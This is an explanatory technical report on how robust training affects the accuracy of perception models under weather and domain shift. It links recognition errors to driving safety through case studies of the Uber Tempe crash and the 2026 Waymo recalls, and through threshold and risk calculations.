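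Gains have been larger for models that link images with text. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) introduces R-Adapt, which focuses on making the early layers of these models robust. Versions of R-Adapt kept average clean accuracy at 64% to 67% across several benchmarks, compared with 49% to 56% for earlier robust fine-tuning methods. The strongest version also reached an average robust accuracy of 57.2%, compared with 48.2% for one of those earlier methods.

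### From classification to objects on the road

*VanillaBench* covers only classification, so its gaps cannot be used to calculate how many objects a robust detector would miss. A detector's results also depend on its boxes and confidence scores, and robust training can change those scores even when the chosen class is right. Wu and colleagues used label smoothing with ε = 0.4, which lowers the target for the correct class from 1 to 0.64 when there are ten classes. A threshold chosen for an ordinary model might discard correct detections from a detector trained this way.

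Robust models may also lose more accuracy when there are more classes. In the fine-tuning results above, the same network lost 11.2 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and 22.0 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100. CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many images per class, which could explain some or all of the difference. Still, a model that has to distinguish dozens of road signs could lose more accuracy than one that only separates vehicles from people.

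An average can also hide a loss concentrated in a few classes. With ten equally common classes, a 4-point drop in average accuracy could mean a loss of 4 points in every class or 40 points in one. Sanyal and colleagues found that robust training tends not to fit unusual training images, which suggests that rare objects may lose the most. Engineers can check this by running the robust model and its ordinary counterpart on the same validation images and comparing their accuracy class by class. They need enough images of each rare class, because with 50 images one mistake changes that class's accuracy by 2 points.

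## Does the trade-off hold for fog, blur and unfamiliar places?

The trade-off usually doesn't hold for fog, blur and unfamiliar places. Models that are more accurate on clean images tend to be more accurate in these conditions too. But training on noise or adversarial perturbations can make a model worse in fog, and fine-tuning a large pretrained model on one dataset can make it worse on others.

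Fog, blur and unfamiliar places matter more to everyday safety than adversarial perturbations do. An attacker has to compute a perturbation and get it into the camera image, while fog and darkness occur naturally and affect every vehicle in the area. They also last for many frames, so the tracker often cannot make up for the missed detections. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) describes visible distortions such as blur and snow as less extreme than adversarial examples but far more common.

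### How researchers test for weather and place

The easiest test to run adds synthetic corruptions to existing images. Michaelis and colleagues applied the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to Cityscapes to create a driving benchmark, Cityscapes-C. Its main score is a detector's average precision, averaged over all corruptions and severity levels. The detector Faster R-CNN scored 36.4% on the original images and 12.2% under corruption, so it kept a third of its performance. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, it kept half. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses a similar benchmark for KITTI, with 27 corruptions for cameras and lidar.

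Synthetic tests leave the scene and its labels unchanged, so any drop in the score comes from the corruption, but the images can be unrealistic. Foggy Cityscapes makes its fog more realistic by using a physical model, in which the share of an object's light that reaches the camera from a distance d is e^(−βd). With β = 0.02 per metre, 37% of the light from a car 50 metres away reaches the camera, and 14% from a car 100 metres away. In fog of this density, Faster R-CNN's average precision was 18.7%, about half its score in clear conditions. In fog a quarter as dense, it was 30.2%.

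Real bad-weather images avoid the problem of realism but are scarce. Foggy Driving, for example, has only 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). Weather labels can also mislead. In BDD100K, a large set of driving videos, Michaelis and colleagues found almost the same detection scores for clear and rainy scenes (27.8% and 27.6%), but many of the "rainy" images showed only wet roads. A detector trained on daytime images scored 30.0% by day and 21.5% at night.

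Researchers test models on unfamiliar places by training them on one dataset and evaluating them on others from different cities or countries. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey, compares segmentation networks trained on artificial street scenes and tested on Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary. DIRL, an older method trained on images from the video game GTA5, reached a mean intersection over union of 41.0%, 39.2% and 41.6%, respectively. These scores combine the effects of new places and of moving from game graphics to photographs. The survey also reports large gains from starting with large pretrained models.

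### A driving benchmark from November 2026

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K. Without further training, they tested the detectors on ACDC, a dataset of real driving scenes in difficult conditions. They used 490 test images in fog, 1,661 in rain, 496 in snow and 487 at night. The table gives the mean average precision for cars, buses, trucks and people at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

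| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 68.2% | 68.8% | 51.7% | 51.6% | 31.7% |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0% | 66.9% | 50.5% | 51.4% | 31.6% |
| YOLOv8n | 60.2% | 60.8% | 42.5% | 46.1% | 25.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9% | 60.0% | 45.2% | 47.0% | 27.8% |
| DETR | 28.0% | 27.1% | 18.1% | 21.1% | 10.4% |

Every detector lost at least half of its score at night, 19% to 35% in rain, and 16% to 24% in snow. Fog appeared to do little harm, and three detectors scored higher in fog than in clear weather, which suggests that ACDC's fog scenes are easier in other ways. The clear images come from a different dataset, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the weather from that of the scene. On Foggy Cityscapes, which allows that separation, dense fog halved the score.

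The two best detectors in clear weather were also the best in every other condition. Lower in the ranking, Faster R-CNN trailed YOLOv8n in clear weather but beat it in rain, snow and darkness. Mahin and colleagues rate Faster R-CNN as the most robust because it kept 80% of its clear-weather score on average, compared with 75% for YOLO11m. YOLO11m still scored higher in all four conditions, so an engineer choosing between the two would probably prefer it.

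At night YOLO11m found 36% of the labelled people, compared with 55% in clear daylight. It also found only 5 of 22 trucks, but one more detection would have raised that share by almost 5 percentage points. Each detector was trained only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance. YOLO11m's confidence scores stayed well calibrated at night, with an average gap of 0.014. This is only partly reassuring, because calibration covers the boxes a detector reports, not the objects it misses.

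The benchmark deliberately leaves bad weather and darkness out of the training data, whereas a company would normally train on such images or restrict when and where its vehicles drive. Segmentation results suggest how much training on the right conditions can help. In *FRIEREN* (2025), a network scored 81.86% on Cityscapes and 61.85% on ACDC without adaptation. Further training on unlabelled ACDC images raised its ACDC score to 66.08%. *LiDSeg* (2026), which uses a different network, reached 75.07% on ACDC after training on that dataset's labels, though night was still the hardest condition.

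### Accuracy on ordinary and shifted images

The pattern at the top of the detector table is common. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers, and compared their accuracy on ordinary and shifted images. For many shifts, the results closely followed a line of the form

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b,

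where Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. If a = 0.7 and b = 0, a model with 95% ordinary accuracy has 87.5% under shift, and one with 99% has 94.8%. The better model still loses accuracy, but it does better on both measures.

| Ordinary test images | Shifted test images | Variation explained by the line (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | the same images with synthetic fog | 0.990 |
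| ImageNet | a new test set collected in the same way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | later images, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | cameras at new locations, pretrained models | 0.881 |

The last two rows are the closest to unfamiliar places, although neither involves driving. Michaelis and colleagues found a similar relation for detectors on COCO. Giving Faster R-CNN a larger main network raised average precision by 5.0 points on clean images and by 5.2 points on corrupted ones.

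Miller and colleagues also tested models after every epoch of training. Early stopping moved a model along the line but not above it. Stopping at 98% training accuracy therefore gives no special robustness to these shifts. If it lowers ordinary test accuracy, it should lower accuracy under shift too.

They explain the line with a simple model in which each class is a cloud of normally distributed points. A shift moves the clouds closer together, changes their spread and pushes them in a random direction. When inputs have very many values, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one a classifier relies on. The push therefore hardly affects accuracy, and the other two changes reduce every classifier's accuracy according to the same formula. The argument fails if an adversary who knows the classifier chooses the direction, which fits the finding that clean accuracy poorly predicts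 robust accuracy.

The linear relationship is also weak for some natural-looking changes. On CIFAR-10, R² was only 0.44 with random pixel noise, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images.

### When higher ordinary accuracy means lower accuracy elsewhere

A model can become more accurate on familiar data by relying on a pattern that fails in a new place. Suppose most cyclists in the training city ride on red lanes, so a model that identifies cyclists by the colour of the ground is right 95% of the time, while one that uses their outline is right 90% of the time. In another city, where red paving marks footpaths, the first model's accuracy falls to 30% and the second's stays at 90%. This resembles the adversarial trade-off, except that a change of city, rather than an attacker, causes the errors.

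*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports this kind of conflict in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. In earlier tests by Miller and colleagues, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% on a new one. Teney and colleagues retrained the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks for one to ten epochs, with ten random starts. For nearly every network, the versions that were more accurate on familiar hospitals were less accurate on the new one.

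Earlier studies missed the inverse relation partly because the differences in ordinary accuracy were small, and partly because they tended to compare different networks after a fixed amount of training. When Teney and colleagues plotted their own results that way, the relation was no longer visible. They found the inverse relation to varying degrees in four of five other datasets.

These cases weaken the usual advice to choose a model by its validation result. In two of the datasets, the epoch with the best ordinary validation accuracy was clearly not the best under shift. A team that wants a detector to work in a new city therefore needs some validation images from outside the training city.

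### Wrong labels and a perfect fit

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested whether fitting every training label can itself reverse the relation. They trained more than 400 networks, with and without label noise, on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the label.

- With noisy labels and 100% training accuracy, networks with higher ordinary accuracy had lower accuracy under shift.
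- With clean labels and 100% training accuracy, the two accuracies rose together.
- With noisy labels but a less than perfect fit, they also rose together, though less closely than with clean labels.

This is the strongest evidence for stopping short of 100% training accuracy to improve performance in unfamiliar places. The reversal requires both wrong labels and misleading clues in the images. The label noise was also extreme, with each label having a 50% chance of being corrupted, so the result does not establish that the same reversal occurs at the error rates of ordinary driving data.

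The explanation is that a model fits wrong labels with the help of many irrelevant features, each of which has a small effect on familiar images. A shift can move many of these features at once. For a linear classifier that uses k irrelevant features, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues prove that a correctly classified image becomes an error with probability at least

1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)).

Here τ and M are the smallest and largest weights on those features, γ is the average push against the correct answer, σ is the spread of the shift, and C is the largest score in favour of the correct class. The bound applies when C is at most kτγ. With weights of 0.1, γ = 0.2, σ = 1 and C = 1, the probability is at least 39% for 100 irrelevant features and 89% for 200. More training data can make this worse, because the number of wrong labels grows with the dataset and the model uses more irrelevant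 features to fit them.

### Why noise training can hurt in fog

An image is a sum of patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness across large areas, such as the transition from road to sky. High frequencies are rapid changes between neighbouring pixels, such as edges and fine texture. Sensor noise adds a lot of high-frequency variation, while blur removes high-frequency detail. Fog and low contrast mainly alter the low frequencies.

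In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 in four ways. The corruption results below are averages over five severity levels.

| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Gaussian blur | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.26% | 67.73% | 72.73% | 89.97% | 82.25% |
| With random pixel noise | 93.69% | 92.33% | 79.07% | 71.94% | 57.03% |
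| Adversarial | 87.25% | 82.75% | 82.13% | 72.63% | 77.00% |
| AutoAugment | 96.93% | 78.34% | 88.40% | 94.63% | 95.26% |

Noise training and adversarial training both teach the network to ignore high frequencies because they are unreliable in the training images. The network then depends more on low frequencies, which hurts accuracy when fog alters them. Adversarial training raised accuracy by 15 points under shot noise, a type of sensor noise, but lowered it by 17 points in fog.

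To check this explanation, Yin and colleagues used a filter to remove high frequencies from a network's input. Accuracy rose from 72.73% to 89.29% under Gaussian blur and fell from 89.97% to 81.91% in fog, the same pattern as with adversarial training. The filter changes only the frequencies available to the network, so this is good evidence that those frequencies are part of the cause.

But they are not the whole cause. Training on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog made the network worse in fog. In the densest fog, accuracy fell from 74.29% to 46.26%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because natural images carry most of their information in the low frequencies.

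The loss in fog is avoidable. AutoAugment, a varied mix of image changes that its designers tuned for clean accuracy, improved the results in every column of the table, even though the researchers had removed its brightness and contrast changes to keep the test fair. Michaelis and colleagues also improved a detector's performance in fog by adding copies of the training images restyled to look like random paintings. On Cityscapes, average precision in the densest fog rose from 18.7% to 26.2%, while on clear images it fell only from 36.4% to 36.3%.

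### What fine-tuning can take away

Fine-tuning a pretrained network can also lower its accuracy on images unlike the new training data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the last layer. Across ten distribution shifts, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on images like the new training data and 59% on shifted images, compared with 83% and 66% for linear probing.

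For example, suppose the true answer is x₁ + x₂ and the pretrained network computes the feature 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, so the last layer only has to multiply it by 2. Suppose also that x₂ is zero in all the training data.

1. Linear probing keeps the feature and learns the multiplier 2, so the model is right everywhere.
2. Fine-tuning, with a multiplier that starts at zero, changes the multiplier and the feature together. The training data contain no information about x₂, so its coefficient in the feature stays at 0.5.
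3. Training ends with a feature of about 1.06x₁ + 0.5x₂ and a multiplier of about 0.94. The prediction is x₁ + 0.47x₂, which fits the training data perfectly and is wrong whenever x₂ matters.

Stopping early does not help, because the multiplier rises steadily from 0 to 0.94 and the weight on x₂ never exceeds 0.47. Training the last layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network helps because the multiplier is already right, so fine-tuning does not change the feature. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, this two-step method was on average 1 point more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on the target data and 10 points more accurate on shifted data. Ordinary fine-tuning can beat linear probing on both kinds of data when the shift is small or the pretrained features are poor.

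The warning against tuning a model too closely to its training set is therefore partly right for pretrained networks, although training accuracy and ordinary validation accuracy may not reveal the harm. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, on ImageNet. Raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ improved ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but reduced accuracy under distribution shift by 8 points.

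Much of the lost robustness is recoverable by averaging the parameters of the model before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α)θ_old + αθ_new.

The table gives results with α = 0.5. The shifted images include sketches, artistic renderings, objects in varied scenes, and photographs chosen because an older network misclassified them.

| CLIP model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
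| Before fine-tuning | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of old and fully fine-tuned | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The averaged model was better on both measures than either of the two networks it was made from. Averaging two independently trained networks normally gives useless results, but here one network's training started from the other's parameters, and accuracy stays high all along the line between the two sets of parameters. The averaged model is a single network, so it needs no extra computing power on a vehicle. Wortsman and colleagues tested only image classification, and the method requires an original model that can already do the task to some degree. A team that fine-tunes a detector would have to test the averaged version on its own images of fog, darkness and new cities.

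## What happens when a machine misrecognises an object?

A misrecognition becomes dangerous when it makes the machine move wrongly or keeps it from braking in time. The same mistake can be harmless or fatal depending on where it happens and, often, on what else fails. In a fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, a test car detected a pedestrian more than five seconds before impact but never classified her correctly. Several failures unrelated to recognition then removed the remaining chances to stop.

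### From the detector to the brakes

When a detector briefly misses an object, the tracker can keep following it if it already has a record of that object. But if a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the detector misses the first few frames, no record exists, and the planner treats the road as free unless another sensor reports an obstacle. The same happens after a long miss, because the tracker eventually deletes a record that no new detection confirms.

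A false detection can make the car brake unnecessarily. If the detector mistakes a reflection for a person, the tracker starts a record, the prediction module assigns it a path, and the planner brakes if that path crosses the car's own. The main danger then comes from the traffic behind. Engineers can make the car wait for three detections in a row before it reacts, but at ten frames a second this also delays its reaction to a real pedestrian by 0.2 seconds.

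Misclassifying an object is harmful mainly because the system uses the class to predict how the object will move. Mistaking a van for a lorry changes little, since both usually follow their lane. If the system mistakes a pedestrian for a vehicle, it may predict movement along the lane when the person is walking across it.

### Equal error rates, unequal danger

Suppose two detectors are each tested on 2,000 objects, counting an object once for every frame it appears in, and each misses 20, so both find 99%. The first misses 20 distant parked cars, each for a single frame. The second misses the same pedestrian for 20 consecutive frames, or two seconds at ten frames a second.

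The table shows how far a car travels during each kind of miss. The last column gives the distance it then needs to stop from speed v, calculated as v²/(2a) with a firm deceleration a of 7 m/s². This ignores the delay before the brakes take full effect.

| Speed | Distance in one frame (0.1 s) | Distance in 2 s | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.8 m | 16.7 m | 5.0 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.4 m | 27.8 m | 13.8 m |
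| 100 km/h | 2.8 m | 55.6 m | 55.1 m |

If a car travelling at 50 km/h misses a parked vehicle 80 metres ahead for one frame, it still has 78.6 metres left when it detects the vehicle. If it misses a pedestrian 40 metres ahead for two seconds, it has 12.2 metres left but needs 13.8 to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 17 km/h. If it had detected the pedestrian immediately, it would have stopped with 26 metres to spare. At 60 km/h, after the same two-second miss, the car hits the pedestrian at about 49 km/h.

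A detector that misses a person in one frame is likely to miss them in the next, because successive frames show the same person in the same clothes and the same poor light. In the benchmark by Mahin and colleagues, YOLO11m missed 64% of the labelled people at night. If errors in successive frames were independent, the chance of missing one person 20 times in a row would be 0.64²⁰, or about 1 in 7,500. Because the errors are likely to be correlated, the real chance is probably higher. Average precision computed on separate images does not measure how long misses last.

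### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo operated by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's experimental software was driving at about 72 km/h, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

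Uber's system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal based on its class. For example, it usually assigned a vehicle in a lane the goal of driving along that lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, which it classed as "other", and treated them as stationary. Whenever the system changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
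|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, collision imminent |

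The woman was crossing the road throughout. Each time the system changed her class, it discarded her earlier positions, and a single position could not show that she was moving sideways. When a class lasted long enough for the system to build up a new history, it used the goal assigned to vehicles or bicycles and predicted that she would travel along the left lane, safely beside the car. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it classified her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible.

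A rough estimate from the recorded speeds puts the car about 48 metres from the point of collision 2.5 seconds before impact. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by up to 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so a correct prediction at that moment could still have prevented the crash. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away, which was too close to stop within the same limits.

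### Which failures were not recognition failures?

The wrong classes were recognition failures, but the rule that discarded her earlier positions was a design choice in the prediction software. The system also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It might have predicted her crossing from her movement alone, but only if it had consistently classed her as a pedestrian.

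The braking rules added to the harm. When the system identified an emergency, it delayed braking for one second to check the hazard and give the operator time to take over. Uber had introduced this delay because it was worried about false alarms, but here it slowed the response to a real person. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. By the time it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, and it was designed not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and began planning a gradual slowdown.

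Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the crash. The brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength at the permitted rate of increase, but only 1.2 seconds remained.

Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with that braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed below 10 mph (16 km/h) before impact in the other three. These simulations assumed ideal sensors, but a track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle also showed that the standard car could avoid the collision or slow down substantially.

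The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond in time.

The investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. They treated misclassification as a foreseeable limitation of an experimental system and criticised Uber for not managing that risk.

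Uber later removed the one-second delay, kept an object's history when its class changed, and allowed for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the system classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This result does not isolate the benefit of better recognition, because Uber had also changed the prediction and braking rules.

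### Waymo's closed lanes in 2026

Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026, and the recall documents list recognition problems as at least a possible cause. In the Phoenix area, cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, according to The Washington Times (2026). On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closure.

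Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, gives two possible explanations: the cars wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The filing does not establish that misrecognition caused any particular incident. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) states without this caution that the vehicles did not recognise the ramp closure signs.

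An earlier recall, in May, concerned how cars responded to a hazard they had detected. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. Better flood detection alone would not correct that fault.

Freeway incidents continued after the June recall. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight more between 1 October and 6 November. Early in November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Its statement in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* cites recurring incursions into active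 construction zones but gives no cause for them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. Wilkins quotes a description of the closed-lane fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, and links it to the recall notice. This description makes misrecognition part of the defect, but it is unclear from it whether the cars missed the cones or detected them and still failed to work out that the lane was closed. A high detection score for cones would not rule out the second kind of error.

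The other November recall, of 4,488 vehicles, concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). A car could make this mistake by misreading the signal or by reading it correctly and then choosing the wrong action, and the description alone does not show which happened.

A Waymo spokesperson quoted by Wilkins said the data confirm that the company is making roads safer by reducing the kinds of crashes that result from human impairment, distraction or error. But crash figures count crashes from all causes, so they do not measure how often a car misrecognises an object. They also omit cases in which a car enters a closed lane without hitting anything.

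### Does a more robust model make the machine safer?

A model with higher robust accuracy makes a machine safer only if its protection from attacks outweighs any extra mistakes on ordinary images. Of the two WRN-28-10 networks discussed earlier, the ordinary one has 96.0% clean accuracy, while the robust one has 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy. If every attack on the ordinary network succeeds, the robust one makes fewer errors only when more than about 5% of all images are attacked. This calculation counts all errors equally, though a single successful attack at a junction could matter more than many harmless mistakes elsewhere.

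Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tested the balance between robustness and accuracy on three robot tasks, using 456 models and several methods meant to reduce the loss of accuracy. They concluded that the accuracy lost still outweighed the robustness gained.

In the driving task, a network estimated the curvature of the road from a camera image and steered a simulated car. The researchers trained networks on summer and winter scenes, with perturbations of 0 to 8 brightness steps. They ran each network 200 times in new summer and winter scenes and 200 times in autumn and at night, and counted how often the car left the road. Most of the ordinarily trained networks completed all the summer and winter runs without a crash. No network trained with the larger perturbations drove safely even in summer and winter,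 and none of the adversarially trained networks drove safely in the autumn and night scenes. The runs tested changes of scene and not attacks, so they measured how much adversarial training worsened driving but not how well it protected against attacks.

In the gesture task, a classifier chose a robot's operating mode from a person's gesture. The table gives clean accuracy on newly collected images and robust accuracy on a separate validation set under perturbations of up to 8 brightness steps.

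| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50 | adversarial, 1 step | 86.1% | 18.9% |
| ResNet50 | adversarial, 4 steps | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| ViT-Small | ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| ViT-Large | ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large | adversarial, 8 steps, with weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% |

The last network, whose training also perturbed its own parameters, is nearly an exception. It was more accurate and far more robust than the ordinary ViT-Large, but about 5 points less accurate than the best ordinary network. The attack in this test was simpler than AutoAttack, so a stronger one might lower the network's robust accuracy.

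In the navigation task, networks turned 541 laser distance readings into one of seven movement commands. Some were trained with a formal guarantee that they would never command the robot to move forward when the readings met a set definition of an obstacle. Earlier trials on a physical robot had suggested that acceptable performance required more than 80% accuracy. The best ordinary network reached 85.7%, while the best guaranteed network reached 78.7% under the loosest definition of an obstacle and 53.9% under the strictest. This lower accuracy does not necessarily mean less safety, because the guarantee excludes one of the most dangerous errors, and some of the other errors may only make the robot stop or turn unnecessarily.

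These results suggest that a better robustness score does not always mean a safer machine. They are weaker evidence about today's largest models, because the driving networks had at most 7.7 million parameters and the gesture dataset had only 2,029 images. Larger datasets and networks have since narrowed the accuracy gap on image benchmarks, but an engineer would still have to test whether a robust model drives better.

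### When the most accurate estimator controls worse

Accuracy and robustness can also conflict after recognition, when software combines uncertain measurements into an estimate of where things are. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, study an estimator that predicts the current position from earlier data and then corrects it with a camera measurement:

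estimate = prediction + k × (measurement − prediction).

The gain k determines how far the estimator trusts the camera. Suppose the prediction has an error variance p of 1 m², the measurement has a noise variance r, and the two errors are independent. The expected squared error of the estimate is

(1 − k)²p + k²r.

If the camera's typical error in clear weather is 0.5 metres, r is 0.25 m² and the most accurate gain, p/(p + r), is 0.8. If rain raises the typical error to 2 metres, r becomes 4 m². If the estimator keeps its old gain, the results change as follows.

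| Gain | Typical error, clear weather | Typical error, rain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (most accurate in clear weather) | 0.45 m | 1.61 m |
| 0.5 (more cautious) | 0.56 m | 1.12 m |

The first estimator gives the camera more weight, which makes it the most accurate in clear weather but also increases its error more when the camera gets worse. Its squared error grows by 0.64 for each unit of added noise variance, compared with 0.25 for the estimator that gives the camera less weight.

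Al Makdah and colleagues prove a general version for linear systems that move over time. Let P(K) be the long-run expected squared error of an estimator with gain K, and let S(K) be the rate at which this error grows as measurement noise increases. Among all estimators with P(K) ≤ δ, the lowest possible S(K) falls strictly as the permitted error δ rises. The limit runs from the Kalman filter, the standard estimator with the lowest expected error when the noise is known, to an estimator that ignores measurements altogether. To prepare for a small change in the noise of total size up to γ, an engineer can minimise

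P(K) + γS(K)

instead of P(K) alone.

In a simulation, a vehicle used camera measurements to follow a path. At the expected noise variance of 0.1, the Kalman filter kept the vehicle closer to the path than a cautious filter did, but the cautious filter did better when the variance rose to 2.5. The Kalman filter was still better when the noise changed only slightly, so the cautious filter is worth using only when conditions may change substantially.

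They also tested six estimators with camera errors generated by a driving simulator in clear and rainy weather. The estimator that was most accurate in clear weather had the largest relative increase in error in rain. Comparing relative increases somewhat favours the cautious estimators, because the same absolute increase is proportionally larger when the initial error is small.

The theorem applies when the noise changes but the estimator has no information about the change and keeps its gain fixed. It measures average performance, not performance under the worst adversarial perturbation. If the estimator in the example above had information about the rain, it could lower its gain to 0.2 and reduce its typical error to 0.89 metres, which is better than either fixed gain. A recognition model that provides accurate uncertainty estimates with its measurements can therefore improve control even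 if the measurements themselves get no better.

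## How is a system kept safe when its recognition is imperfect?

Engineers keep a machine safe by designing the rest of the system so that recognition errors rarely cause harm. They set the detection threshold according to how much harm each kind of error could do, combine sensors that fail in different conditions, and restrict where and when the machine operates. They also make it slow down or stop when its recognition becomes unreliable. A model's accuracy alone does not determine safety, because the accuracy needed can differ from place to place.

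Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW assessed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. For hazards that appear suddenly, they estimate the number of injuries per hour as

λ × p_b × p_c × p_i,

where λ is the number of times per hour that the hazard occurs, p_b is the probability that the system responds wrongly, p_c is the probability that a wrong response leads to a collision, and p_i is the probability that the collision injures someone.

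Suppose a system fails to react to 1 in 10,000 pedestrians who step into its path. Half of these failures end in a collision, and a fifth of the collisions cause a severe injury. If a pedestrian steps out once in 10,000 hours, as might happen in motorway traffic jams, the system causes one severe injury per billion hours. If one steps out every hour, as in a city, the system causes one severe injury per 100,000 hours. The risk is 10,000 times higher in the city, even though recognition is equally accurate in both places.

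### Choosing the detection threshold

Raising a detector's score threshold reduces false detections but makes the detector miss more real objects. In a hypothetical test, the recordings contain 1,000 pedestrians in the car's path.

| Threshold | Missed pedestrians | False pedestrians | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 200 | 210 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 15 | 75 |

A miss mostly harms pedestrians, while a false report mostly harms the car's passengers and the people in the vehicles behind, because the car may brake hard for no reason. The higher threshold removes 185 false reports but adds 50 misses, so the lower threshold is safer if the average miss does more than 3.7 times as much harm as the average false report. Engineers can also use two thresholds, so that the car slows gently at a score of 0.3 and brakes hard only at 0.7.

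The international standard ISO 21448 includes an example of how to limit false braking, which Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain. An emergency braking system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. The average distance between such collisions is

B = M/A,

where M is the distance that all vehicles drive in a year and A is the number of rear-end collisions. With 600 billion kilometres and 300,000 collisions, B is 2 million kilometres. If false braking occurs at random at a constant average rate, test cars have to drive about 3B, or 6 million kilometres, without a single case to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the limit.

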